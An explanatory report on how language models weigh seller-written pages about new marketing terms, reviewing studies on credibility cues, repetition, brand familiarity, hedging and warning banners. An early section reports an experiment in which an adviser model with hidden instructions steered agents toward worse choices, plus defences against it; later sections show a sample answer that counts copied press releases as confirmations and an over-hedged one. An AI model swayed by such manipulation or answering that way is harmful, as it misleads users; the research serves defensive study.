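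A second model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent the agent suggestions. Its hidden instructions were either to help the agent or to steer it towards a worse choice. Without suggestions, the agents solved about 71% of the tasks on average. Helpful suggestions raised this to 91%, and harmful ones cut it to about 31%. In the shopping task, harmful suggestions lowered the agents' scores by 46 percentage points.

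Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate the suggested action from −1 (works against the goal) to 1 (the best possible action). Harmful suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. The models could therefore usually tell them apart when asked, but didn't reliably use that judgement when they acted.

A warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 points on average. A more elaborate method recovered 36 points by keeping the persuasive text away from the decision:

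1. One query reads the advice and extracts only the action it recommends.
2. A second query rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the advice.
3. A third query chooses an action on its own, also without seeing the advice.
4. A formula updates the agent's trust in the adviser and compares it with the agent's usual success rate. The agent follows whichever is higher.

Trust starts at 0.5. With the researchers' settings, a first rating of *v* above zero raises trust to 0.5 + *v*² ÷ 4. An agent that normally succeeds 70% of the time will therefore follow a first piece of advice only if it rates the action at about 0.9 or more. A clearly favourable rating of 0.6 raises trust only to 0.59, so the agent ignores the advice.

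When the adviser was helpful, this strict method lowered success by 17 points compared with no protection, and the simple warning lowered it by 16. Either would probably make an assistant less willing to use both a seller's exaggerations and its accurate information.

The setting was also more hostile than ordinary marketing, since the adviser knew the right answer and tailored its messages to the situation. The test covered only ten shopping tasks. The agents had the listings, so they still had something to judge when a query left out the advice. But an assistant asked about basket empathy scoring would have almost nothing to read without the seller's page.

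### Signs of credibility

Early work suggested that how credible a text looked had little effect on models' answers. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models contentious questions (such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer) and two real web paragraphs supporting opposite answers. They counted how often the model's answer matched each paragraph, then edited some of the paragraphs and counted again.

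Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective didn't help a paragraph, and sometimes hurt it. Adding a line at the top saying the text was about the question helped considerably. A page by whoever coined a term would usually have that advantage without the added line, because it is already about the term.

Wan and colleagues tested models from 2023. They withheld web addresses and told the models to use only the text, so the experiment couldn't show how models treat a source they can identify. Later experiments tested this, and also found that newer models respond strongly to some signs of rigour.

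#### Statistics that can't be right

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company kept. One source was an analyst, who gave only a figure in some versions. In others, the analyst described a sensible method and added statistics that were either valid or impossible.

In one example, the analyst had studied 2,400 accounts and put customer retention at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. That interval, which shows how precise the estimate is, was far too narrow for 2,400 accounts. The other sources averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but still gave the analyst significant weight and settled on 52% to 55%. On a scale from 0 (the other sources' average) to 1 (the analyst's estimate), that is about 0.8 to 0.9.

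Across all models and subjects, impossible statistics had about 74% of the extra influence on the models' estimates that valid ones had. A rational reader would have given them no extra weight. Jargon from an unsuitable method had little effect on the estimates, so the models didn't respond this way to all technical language.

Pradhan and Goley argue that models can spot such errors but don't use this ability when they combine sources. That fits the retention example, since all six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim on its own. It fits their marketing example about the return on advertising less well, since the models found the specific flaw in only 0% to 23% of reviews, so most of them apparently didn't know what was wrong.

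The researchers also report that instructions to check the statistics led to blanket scepticism, because models that relied less on the impossible statistics also relied less on the valid ones. Their figures show that this was less true of some models. When told to verify that the numbers were consistent, Claude Opus 4.5 reduced its reliance on the impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.43, but its reliance on the valid ones only from 0.68 to 0.63. Sonnet 4.5 reduced its reliance on both by about the same amount.

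A vendor could exploit this by adding a sample size and a precise range to the claim "halves audit time". But the analyst in the experiment was a colleague rather than a seller, and the model could compare the analyst's figures with those from three other sources. The study doesn't show how much a model would rely on the same statistics if they appeared on the only page about a product.

#### Reliability and popularity

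In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a source's track record affects how far a model changes its answer. They asked 13 models, the newest being GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a named news outlet had given a particular answer, and asked again. The claimed answer was the true one multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. If the true answer was 60, the model might be told 20, 30, 60, 120 or 180.

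The outlets were 132 real news sites with published reliability ratings. A discerning model would change its answer more for a reliable outlet than for an unreliable one, but the models did so only about as often as chance would predict. An outlet's popularity had about twice as much effect as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true claims, but no better at telling reliable outlets from unreliable ones. Simple instructions, such as asking the model to rate the outlet's reliability first, helped somewhat.

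The models in the experiment received one outside source at a time, as they would with a lone product page. But Ashkinaze and colleagues measured an outlet's general reliability, not its stake in the claim, and the models usually had some knowledge of their own. A model may be easier to sway on a new term because it has no earlier answer, but the experiment doesn't test that.

### Repetition by a weak source

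In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested what happens when a less credible source repeats itself. They used 13 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They invented all the people, places, products, organisations and sources to keep the models from relying on what they already knew.

The researchers built 7,440 pairs of equally plausible descriptions that differed in one detail, such as a person's profession or an event's budget. They showed the model both descriptions as tables, asked it to choose the correct detail, and measured how much its choice shifted when they added sources. For example, if a model gave one answer a 50% chance without sources, and 65% when that answer came from a government agency and the other from a social media user, its preference for the agency was 15 percentage points.

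All 13 models preferred information with a source to information without one. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

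Two differences may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding by Ashkinaze and colleagues that models barely distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. First, an agency's name shows what kind of source it is, whereas their study used only news outlets, so a model needed information about each outlet's record. Second, the model here compared two sources directly, with nothing else to separate them. A model may therefore rank a government agency above a blogger but fail to distinguish a careful trade magazine from one that reprints press releases.

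#### Repeated text or more sources

The researchers then set one government agency against social media users in three ways:

| How the social media version appeared | Average shift from the original preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.9 points |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points |

Repeating the table made every model prefer the social media version, even when the same user was the source both times. Printing the table twice had nearly the full effect, and naming a second user added only about 4 points. When the researchers named two users but printed the table once, most models still preferred the agency.

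This is nearly the opposite of counting origins. If the models behaved the same way with Orvane's pages, ten reprints would sway them more than one page that named ten customers. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

The models also rarely declined to choose. In another version, Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", which was the right answer when neither table had a source. Seven of the 13 models gave it a probability of 3% or less, and only one, Qwen2.5-32B, gave it more than 50%. For most models, adding sources changed that probability little.

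#### Training a model to ignore copies

Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned one of the smaller models, Gemma-3-4B, to reduce the effect of repetition. An unchanged copy of the model served as the teacher and received pairs of conflicting tables without repetition. The model being trained received the same pairs, sometimes with one table repeated, and learned to match the teacher's answers either way. They trained it on 1,500 pairs with newspapers and private individuals as sources, then tested it on pairs with government agencies and social media users as sources, with a prompt to consider credibility.

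The effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6 when a table without a source appeared twice against one from a government agency, and from 33.2 points to 7.2 when a social media user repeated a table. However, the model's preference for government information over information with no source also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5, while its preference for government agencies over social media users rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

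The training also made the model treat two users with separate tables more like two users named above a single table. That is desirable if one user copied the other, but not if both checked the fact for themselves. A model that learned to ignore all repetition could undervalue agreement between independent sources.

The experiment resembles the case of a new term because the model knows nothing about the subject beforehand. But the models always saw a conflicting version, the copies were identical, and the models had to choose a short answer without reasoning. Ten pages about Orvane, by contrast, would agree with one another and might differ in wording. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their remedy works with more realistic material.

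### Sales cues and familiar names

When the shop owner asks which service to buy, the assistant has to compare sellers, and different kinds of marketing come into play. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, tested models on shopping requests with a clear best answer. One product met every requirement, while the others missed one. The researchers then added a sales cue to one of the worse products. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the model chose the best product, before and after:

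| Cue added to a worse product | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sales figures | 86.5 → 62.5 | 84.0 → 55.5 | 86.0 → 66.5 | 89.5 → 71.0 |
| False claim to be from a top brand | 86.5 → 76.5 | 93.5 → 84.5 | 86.0 → 77.5 | 89.5 → 84.0 |
| Urgency, such as a flash sale | 86.5 → 84.0 | 72.0 → 72.5 | 86.0 → 68.0 | 89.5 → 90.0 |

A claim of high sales hurt every model's performance more than any other cue did, while urgency seriously misled only GPT-4o. High sales can be weak evidence of quality, but here the product failed one of the buyer's stated requirements. With a prompt that warned about such cues, GPT-4o lost 8.5 points to the sales claim instead of 19.5.

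The cues sway the model mainly when the options are similar in quality. In a hiring version of the test, when the other candidates fell short on two of three criteria instead of one, GPT-4o chose the best candidate at least 98% of the time, whatever the cue. Tang and colleagues always gave the model enough information to find the best option, but an assistant often lacks that information for a new service. A line such as "trusted by 10,000 shops" might then sway it even more, though the study didn't test this.

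#### When the newcomer loses out

A preference for popular products can also lead a model to underrate a good new one. In an audit published in November 2026, *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri put several versions of 80 shopping questions for the Italian market to models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, and collected 19,200 answers. The most popular fifth of brands, measured by Google searches for their names, received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions and citations as the average brand.

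Web search barely changed this pattern. A brand with ten times the search volume of another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with web search off, and 0.89 more with it on. This may be because the model selects some brands before it searches. In travel, GPT-5.5's first search included 45% of the most popular brands it went on to mention, but only 7% of the least popular. Adding a short description of the buyer's circumstances reduced the advantage of popular brands, so the shop owner might get a slightly more varied list if she described her budget and needs.

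Popular brands may be better, so Monaco and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. Four models ranked five real product pages, and the researchers changed only the brand and product names on one of them. That page's average rank, where 1 is best, fell from 3.21 with the real names to 3.65 with invented ones.

The models apparently ranked brands higher if their names were familiar, or lower if they were unfamiliar, but how famous a brand was didn't seem to matter. When the researchers put other real brands' names on the page, a better-known brand ranked no higher than a less-known one, within the precision of the test. Even the less-known brand ranked 0.19 places above the invented one.

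Some caution about an unknown company is reasonable, because it has no record of honouring refunds or staying in business. But a lack of information about a seller isn't evidence that its product is worse. The average loss of 0.44 places is small, but it could drop a good newcomer from the list if an assistant recommends only its top three.

The experiment also bears on whether the shop owner should pay for AEO. GPT-5.5 rewrote the page in three ways that are meant to appeal to AI systems, without adding or removing facts. The rewrites moved the page up only 0.02 places on average, and the results rule out a gain of more than about 0.05. A seller who offers only to reword her pages should therefore have to show better evidence that rewording works. Web search was off in this part of the study, though, so the result doesn't show whether rewording helps a search engine find a page.

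A language model could therefore give the same seller's claims too much weight when the seller's page is the only source on basket empathy scoring, and too little when the owner asks which service to buy.

### Which errors are well shown and which are inferred

The best-supported finding is that language models give too much weight to popularity. Ashkinaze, Schuster, Tang and Monaco and their colleagues all found this error, in tests involving news outlets, fictional facts, shopping requests and live AI search. The effect of repeated text is also well established for the 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested, but none of those is a current leading model. Robinson and colleagues showed that much newer models can follow advice they rate as harmful, but used only 24 tasks. Only one study shows that models put invented brands at a disadvantage, but it was large and carefully controlled.

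Models may trust a seller too much when its page is the only source, but this is still an inference. The results on YouTube sponsorships suggest it, and nearly three-quarters of the answers that relied on planted pages carried no warning. But the sponsorship study measured consistency rather than excess trust, and an answer without a warning doesn't show how confident the model was. Ten reworded press releases may also sway a model as much as identical copies do, but that is an inference too.

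The evidence is weakest on whether models can accept a seller's definition of its term while doubting its claims about results. Each experiment asked for one kind of judgement, such as a rating, a number or a choice. None tested whether a model that had become more sceptical about a product's benefits would still accept the seller's definition.

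## Writing the answer and flagging weak evidence

An assistant can accept a seller's definition of a term while doubting the results the seller claims, as long as its wording makes the difference clear. If a finance manager asks about "tessellated compliance", the assistant can state plainly what Orvane, the seller, means by it, and be much more tentative about its effect on audit time. The assistant has to choose how much of her question to answer, then explain what is wrong with the evidence for the rest.

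### How much to answer

Declining to answer makes sense when the assistant has found nothing and could only guess the term's meaning from its words, because it avoids spreading false claims. But the shop owner still has an offer in her inbox, and if the assistant tells her nothing, she will probably read the seller's page on her own.

A seller's page is good evidence of how the seller uses a term, and a definition with attribution ("Orvane uses this phrase to mean...") relies on the page only for that. But sellers often build a sales claim into the definition, so the assistant has to separate the two. In "a method that halves audit time by splitting the audit into small checks", the definition is splitting the audit into small checks, and the untested claim is that this halves audit time. Attributing the whole phrase to Orvane doesn't tell the reader which part is which.

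An assistant can also relate the term to older ones. This is often the most useful thing it can do, since "continuous auditing" leads the finance manager to writers who have never heard of Orvane. But the assistant may wrongly treat two terms as the same. Even Forrester, which is sceptical of AEO, sees some difference from SEO, so it would be fair to say "AEO grew out of SEO, and people dispute how much is new", but too strong to say "AEO is just SEO".

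The shop owner really wants a verdict, which needs the most evidence and depends on things she knows and the assistant doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service costs $300 a month, has a 20% chance of working, and would add $900 a month to her profit if it works.

- On a one-year contract, she gains $180 a month on average and pays $300, so she should expect to lose $1,440 over the year.
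- If she can cancel after one month, and a month is enough to tell, she has a 20% chance of gaining $7,200 over the year and an 80% chance of losing $300. On average she gains $1,200.

The better decision differs between the two cases, even though the evidence about the service is the same. An assistant that can't say whether the service works can still tell her to avoid the long contract and agree beforehand on what she will measure.

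### When a mistake costs more

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, includes a ranking of outcomes that helps with this choice. From best to worst, the October 2025 version ranks a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025).

When to hedge or abstain depends on how much worse each outcome is than the next, which the ranking doesn't show. The scores below are invented and differ only in the penalty for a wrong answer, which is ten times higher for the safety of a supplement than for a software term.

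| | Software term | Safety of a supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4 | 4 |
| Hedged and right | 3 | 3 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −2 | −20 |
| Confident and wrong | −6 | −60 |
| A hedged answer beats no answer if the chance of being right is above | 40% | 87% |
| A confident answer beats a hedged one above | 80% | 98% |

For the software term, a hedged answer with probability *p* of being right scores 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero when *p* is more than 0.4. The same method gives the other thresholds.

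The earlier calculation estimated a 92% probability that Orvane means what its site says. With the software scores, the assistant should state that definition plainly. With the supplement scores, a claim with the same probability would need a hedge. The stakes depend on the claim rather than the product, though, since a mistake about what a supplement's name means is usually as harmless as one about a software buzzword.

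The claim that Orvane's method halves audit time had a probability of 23%, so the assistant shouldn't endorse it. The finance manager learns more if the assistant tells her that nobody has tested the claim than if it says "probably not". The 23% would justify that answer, but the figure depends on an invented starting point.

The scores also count every wrong answer equally, which is unrealistic for supplements. Wrongly telling a parent that "Ulvexa" is safe for a child may lead to the child being harmed, while wrongly calling it unsafe means missing out on a product that was probably optional. So an assistant needs much more evidence to reassure the parent than to advise waiting.

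An assistant that abstains on safety shouldn't stay silent either. *Large Language Models as Information Sources* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups in which ten health professionals and ten members of the public discussed AI answers about vaccines, opioid addiction and violence between partners. The researchers conclude that leaving out a critical detail can do as much harm as a false statement. The study identifies kinds of fault but has too few participants to show how common they are. For Ulvexa, the critical detail is that only the seller vouches for it. The assistant should say so and advise the parent not to give it to the child until a pharmacist has checked the ingredients. It should also look up the ingredients itself, since independent researchers may have studied them under their ordinary names.

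### Four different gaps

"Information on this topic is limited" could mean at least four things, and the user should do something different about each.

| Flag | When it is true | What would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| I don't know this term | The model learned nothing useful in training and hasn't searched | A search, or the email in which the user saw the term |
| Little has been written about it | A search found few pages, whoever wrote them | Older work under another name, or time |
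| What exists comes from people selling it | The authors of the pages gain if readers believe them | A test or a customer's account from someone with no stake |
| My information may be out of date | The model learned about the term, but its meaning, price or evidence may have changed | A recent page with a date on it |

An answer may need any combination of these warnings. An answer about basket empathy scoring should warn that there are few pages about the term and that sellers wrote them. An answer about "answer engine optimization" (AEO) needs the warning about sellers but not the one about few pages, since sellers have written a great deal about it. A model that learned about AEO from articles on voice search, and can't look anything up, should also warn that its information may be old. Bixonimania had few pages about it and no product to sell, so an answer about it needed the warning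 about few pages rather than the one about sellers.

Using the wrong flag can mislead as much as using none. If an assistant has read all twelve pages about tessellated compliance and then writes "I'm not familiar with this term", the finance manager may assume that a better-informed assistant could vouch for it. The opposite mistake is to write "little has been written about this" with web search off, because the model is then making a claim about the web from memory alone.

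Before the assistant can honestly use the flag about sellers, it has to look for other authors, under older names as well as the new one. Even then, "I found no independent test" is safer than "there are no independent tests", because the search may have missed one.

A flag on weak evidence is more useful when the assistant also states what would strengthen it. To do that, the assistant has to identify what is missing. If it tries to finish the sentence "this would be more convincing if...", it will quickly notice whether it lacks pages, neutral authors or recent dates.

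### Three answers about tessellated compliance

Suppose the finance manager asks what tessellated compliance is and whether it would halve her company's audit time. The assistant has sorted the Orvane pages and found the older literature on continuous auditing.

A poor answer would be:

> Tessellated compliance is a modern approach that splits the yearly audit into small, overlapping checks throughout the year. Multiple sources confirm that it halves audit time. Leading companies are adopting it to stay ahead of regulators.

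An over-hedged answer would be:

> I may be wrong, but tessellated compliance might be some kind of approach to compliance. Information about it is limited and may be biased or out of date. Results can vary, so I suggest consulting a qualified professional.

A good answer would be:

> Orvane, which sells audit software, uses "tessellated compliance" to mean splitting a yearly audit into small, overlapping checks throughout the year. The idea is close to continuous auditing, an older practice with its own research. Orvane says its method halves audit time. Ten other pages repeat this, but they all take it from one Orvane press release, and I found no independent test. Before you pay, you could ask for audit hours before and after from a customer you can call, and whether the shorter audits still caught as many problems.

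The opening sentence of the poor answer gives the meaning correctly but omits Orvane's name, so the phrase sounds like an established auditing term. The word "modern" also adds praise that no source supports. "Multiple sources confirm" is the worst part, because it counts ten copies as ten separate confirmations. The line about leading companies has no support either. Zhou and colleagues list exaggeration as a separate fault from misinformation, and this answer contains both.

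The over-hedged answer contains no false statement, but it hedges in the wrong place. "Might refer to some kind of approach" omits the definition, which was the assistant's best-supported information. The next sentence combines three flags. The warning that the material may be out of date has no basis, since the term is new and the assistant has just searched. "May be biased" is too weak, because the assistant knows that Orvane wrote the press release and gains from it. The advice to consult a professional doesn't tell the finance manager what to ask, and she may well be the relevant professional herself.

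The good answer states the definition without hedging but attributes it to Orvane. It names Orvane's business in the same sentence so that the reader can see why the later claim needs checking. It uses "close to" when comparing the term with continuous auditing because the assistant hasn't shown that the two are identical. "Orvane says" is accurate but weak on its own, since readers often skip over such phrases, so the next sentence explains how much weight the repetition deserves and what evidence is missing. The answer ends with questions about facts that a customer could confirm or deny.

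Zhou and colleagues report that participants took the order of a list to show importance, even when the list wasn't meant as a ranking. Putting the audit-time claim at the top and the missing test under "other considerations" would therefore mislead readers, even if every sentence were true.

The good answer runs to about 95 words, and some users want fewer. A voice assistant could say, "It's Orvane's name for something close to continuous auditing. Orvane says it halves audit time, but I found no independent test." This version leaves out the press release and the questions, but it still tells the user whose term it is, what the similar older term is, and that the assistant found no independent test.

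### What developers ask their models to do

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of. The model should also approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side.

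Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, adds that the model shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. She also quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Both articles draw on the same OpenAI announcement, which is good enough evidence of what OpenAI intends but little evidence of how its models behave.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The 2025 version's detailed advice on uncertainty is therefore probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's thinking, though individual passages may have changed.

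In that version, OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The model should weigh how uncertain it is and how much harm a wrong answer would do. By that test, the answer should say that evidence on audit time is missing, because that bears directly on whether the finance manager buys, but it should leave out doubt about who first used the phrase.

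Several of OpenAI's examples fit new terms well:

- Asked for the population of Paraguay, the model should search rather than give an old census figure from memory.
- Asked for a cryptographic hash (a fixed-length code computed from a text) that it hasn't memorised, it should admit that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that computes it. This names both the gap and the remedy.
- Asked a hard mathematics problem, it shouldn't simply reply that the question is too hard.

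OpenAI also lists types of uncertainty, including limited knowledge, outdated information, an unclear request and predictions about the future. The flags "I don't know this term" and "my information may be out of date" fit this list, but the flag about sellers has no entry of its own. The nearest suggested wording is "If my sources are correct". A model could use this to hedge about Orvane without mentioning that Orvane is the source.

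OpenAI counts it as a lie of omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. If a model knows that every page about a term traces back to the seller and leaves this out, it seems to break that rule, even if it hedges carefully. OpenAI also says that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, assistants didn't meet that standard, because they warned about planted pages far more often when the question was sceptical.

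Developers who build on OpenAI's models can change some of these defaults. In the 2025 version, OpenAI lets developers instruct the model to argue from a particular point of view, and acknowledges that users may not know about the instruction. The exception is where users expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT. A chatbot on Orvane's website could therefore describe tessellated compliance much more favorably than ChatGPT should, even if the same model runs both.

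Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants its model Claude to think and behave. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec, but the two companies ask for much the same thing on uncertainty. In the January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to admit when it lacks knowledge and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also asks Claude to be sceptical of content from unreliable websites. That is sensible, but it doesn't cover a generally reliable site whose owner has a stake in a particular claim.

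Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Questions about new terms would make good hard cases, because the model has to trust some parts of a page and distrust others, which it can't learn to do just by becoming more confident or more cautious overall.

### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

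Hedging is useful only if a model does it more often when it is wrong. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer very difficult academic questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. The models often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

That result probably exaggerates the problem, because the exam includes only questions that leading models of the time had failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 70% confidence and gets 700 right. A tester who kept only the 300 it missed would record 70% confidence and 0% accuracy. The effect is weaker for models that weren't used to choose the questions, but many questions that misled other models will probably mislead them too. The models tested are also old now, so the exam is better evidence that stated confidence can be badly wrong than of how far off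 current assistants are.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence, taken from the probabilities they assign to possible answers, with people's confidence in those answers. People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's judgements moved closer to the model's real accuracy.

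This is encouraging for hedges in general but less so for marketing terms. The method conveys the model's own confidence to the reader, which helps only if that confidence is low when it should be. Ten copies of a press release may make a model highly confident. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a table influenced all 13 of their models, so wording that accurately reflects such a model's confidence could pass the mistake on to the user.

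An assistant can rely less on stated confidence by giving the reasons for it. The finance manager can check "ten pages, one press release, no independent test" but not "I'm 23% confident". OpenAI also advises against percentages unless the user or developer asks for them, and prefers ordinary phrases such as "I think" and "it might be". But one reader may take "might" to mean a 50% chance and another a remote possibility, which is a further reason to state the evidence too.

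### Google's warning banners

The largest real-world trial of data void warnings took place on Google's results pages. Robertson and colleagues gathered 1.4 million searches that people had shared as links on social media. They ran each search on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, and recorded whether the warning banner appeared.

In each round, about 1% of searches produced a banner, nearly always the low-relevance kind, which appears when Google can't find a good match. The low-quality banner, which warned that some results "may not have reliable information on this topic", would suit a new marketing term much better, but it was extremely rare.

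| | October 2023 | March 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with a low-quality banner | 0.021% | 0.015% | 0% |
| Searches whose results came mainly from low-quality sites | 0.83% | 0.72% | 0.63% |

The second row covers results pages whose websites had an average quality score of 0.5 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. In October 2023, Google put the low-quality banner on only 0.45% of those pages. The researchers also trained a model on Google's choices to find similar pages without a banner, and it flagged 29 to 58 times as many pages as Google had.

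Only 17.9% of the pages that carried a banner in October 2023 were on sites that scored below 0.5, so the banners weren't reserved for the lowest-scoring sites. This doesn't prove that the other banners were mistakes, since a good site can host a bad page. But a user couldn't have learned much from whether a banner was there.

#### Banners that came and went

Of the 301 searches that had a low-quality banner in October 2023, 154 had lost it by March 2024, while 74 others had gained one. The search results had changed a lot in those months, so some turnover was reasonable.

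To separate the two, Robertson and colleagues repeated the 301 searches 73 times in June 2024, a few hours apart. The banner always appeared for 40 searches, never appeared for 166, and appeared only some of the time for 90. The remaining 5 returned no results. On average, 3.2% of the searches with a banner had lost it by the next check. A search for "mrna prions", which consistently brought up anti-vaccine material, had a banner in 56 of the 73 checks. The researchers looked for a rule based on which pages appeared and how high they ranked, but found none that explained every case.

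Google lets users restrict a search to one website. In the same study, none of these restricted searches produced a low-quality banner, even when the website had a quality score of zero. Anyone could therefore share a link to such a search and send readers to a page of bad results with no warning.

Low-quality banners stopped appearing in the researchers' data in August 2024. Google's ranking update that month doesn't seem to have made them unnecessary by improving the results. Among searches that had a banner in both earlier rounds, average site quality was 0.627 in March and 0.619 in September. Robertson and colleagues infer that Google had either switched the system off or made it extremely cautious.

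The shop owner probably wouldn't have seen a banner even in 2023. Low site quality was the best predictor of the low-quality banner, followed by words associated with conspiracy theories, and a software vendor's site usually has neither problem. The low-relevance banner wouldn't have helped either, because the seller's page matches "basket empathy scoring" perfectly. An assistant that reads the pages can notice that they all come from the seller, which is a better reason for a warning than the sites' reputation or how closely their words match the query.

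### What warnings do to readers

Robertson and colleagues didn't measure whether the banners changed anyone's mind. They cite earlier experiments in which warnings generally helped people judge low-quality or biased search results, but also one in which warnings that a source's reputation was unknown may have slightly reduced trust in accurate sources. "I found no independent source" is a similar warning, so it could reduce readers' trust in honest newcomers as well as dishonest ones.

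Hedges in AI answers can make people more careful. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers contained first-person hedges, such as the one in the title, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. A warning about weak evidence may therefore work better in the first person, as in "I found no independent test" rather than "evidence is limited".

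Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning about motives. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans gave their view on a political question, talked with a model instructed to change it, and gave their view again. Some of them first read a warning that AI systems can make honest mistakes but that people can also prompt them to persuade, for example by presenting only one side of an issue.

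Without a warning, people's views moved about 8 points out of 100 in the model's direction. Warnings cut that movement by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). General trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which wasn't statistically significant.

The result transfers only partly to the shop owner. Her assistant has no instructions to persuade her, and she needs to know about the motive of the people who wrote its sources. Every model in the experiment was also used to persuade people, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the warning would have made people dismiss good information from an even-handed model too. Orchinik and Rand also caution that warnings may work differently when the issue is a factual belief rather than a political attitude.

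#### General or specific

One objection to flags is that people stop noticing a warning they see all the time. This objection is strongest for fixed notices such as "AI can make mistakes". Because such a notice appears with every answer, right or wrong, it doesn't help a reader judge whether a particular answer is right. If she does react to it, she can only trust everything a little less, including the parts that deserve her trust.

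Orchinik and Rand found no support for the usual reply that specific warnings protect people better when they tested a version of it in their second experiment, which had 1,216 participants. One group read the general warning, and another read the same text plus a statement of which view the model would argue for. The general warning reduced the change in people's views by 3.2 points and the longer one by 3.5, a difference far from statistically significant. Both confidence intervals were about 7 points wide, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for either warning.

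The experiment also doesn't resolve the objection about frequency, because each participant had only one conversation and saw at most one warning, too few to get used to them. An assistant that flagged every vendor's page might do well in such a test, but its users might start ignoring the flags within weeks. The number of false alarms would depend on how common badly supported claims are.

A better reason to use specific flags is that they help the user decide what to do. A general warning might make the finance manager doubt everything she reads about tessellated compliance, including the definition, which is almost certainly right. If the model instead writes "I found no independent test of the claim about audit time," she knows which claim to doubt and what to ask Orvane for. An experiment that measured only how far people's views moved would not detect either benefit.

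## Changing training and retrieval

An assistant can honestly write "I found no independent test" only if it has kept track of who wrote its sources. Models don't do this reliably on their own, but developers can help by changing the training data, fine-tuning, retrieval or the product that displays the answer.

### Marking who said what in the training data

The simplest change is to remove copies from the training data. If forty sites carry Orvane's press release, a model trained on all of them is trained on its claims forty times. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues showed in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) that models trained without near-duplicates reproduced memorised text about ten times less often. But deduplication software mostly compares wording, so it can miss copies that a seller has had reworded. Removing copies can also leave only one instance of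 a definition, which may not be enough for a model to learn it.

The surviving copy still doesn't tell the model whose claim it was. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tested a way to teach this:

1. Give every document a short label.
2. Continue training the model on the documents with their labels inserted.
3. Fine-tune it on questions about half of the documents, with answers that end in the right label.
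4. Test it on questions about the other half.

The experiment used a small model with 1.1 billion parameters and 100,000 documents about fictitious people, each with an identifying label. When the label followed every sentence, the model's first choice of source was the right document for 47.3% of the questions it had answered correctly. Repeating the label increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A single label at the start or end worked poorly, probably because the model linked it to the whole document instead of to each fact. A single label at the end did work reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before naming it, but that makes every answer slower.

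Each fact in this experiment came from exactly one document, so the experiment did not test how a model handles a fact reprinted in several documents. Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia, to save money. That would be a mistake for marketing terms, because it would leave sellers' pages unlabelled, and those are the pages whose origin users most need to know.

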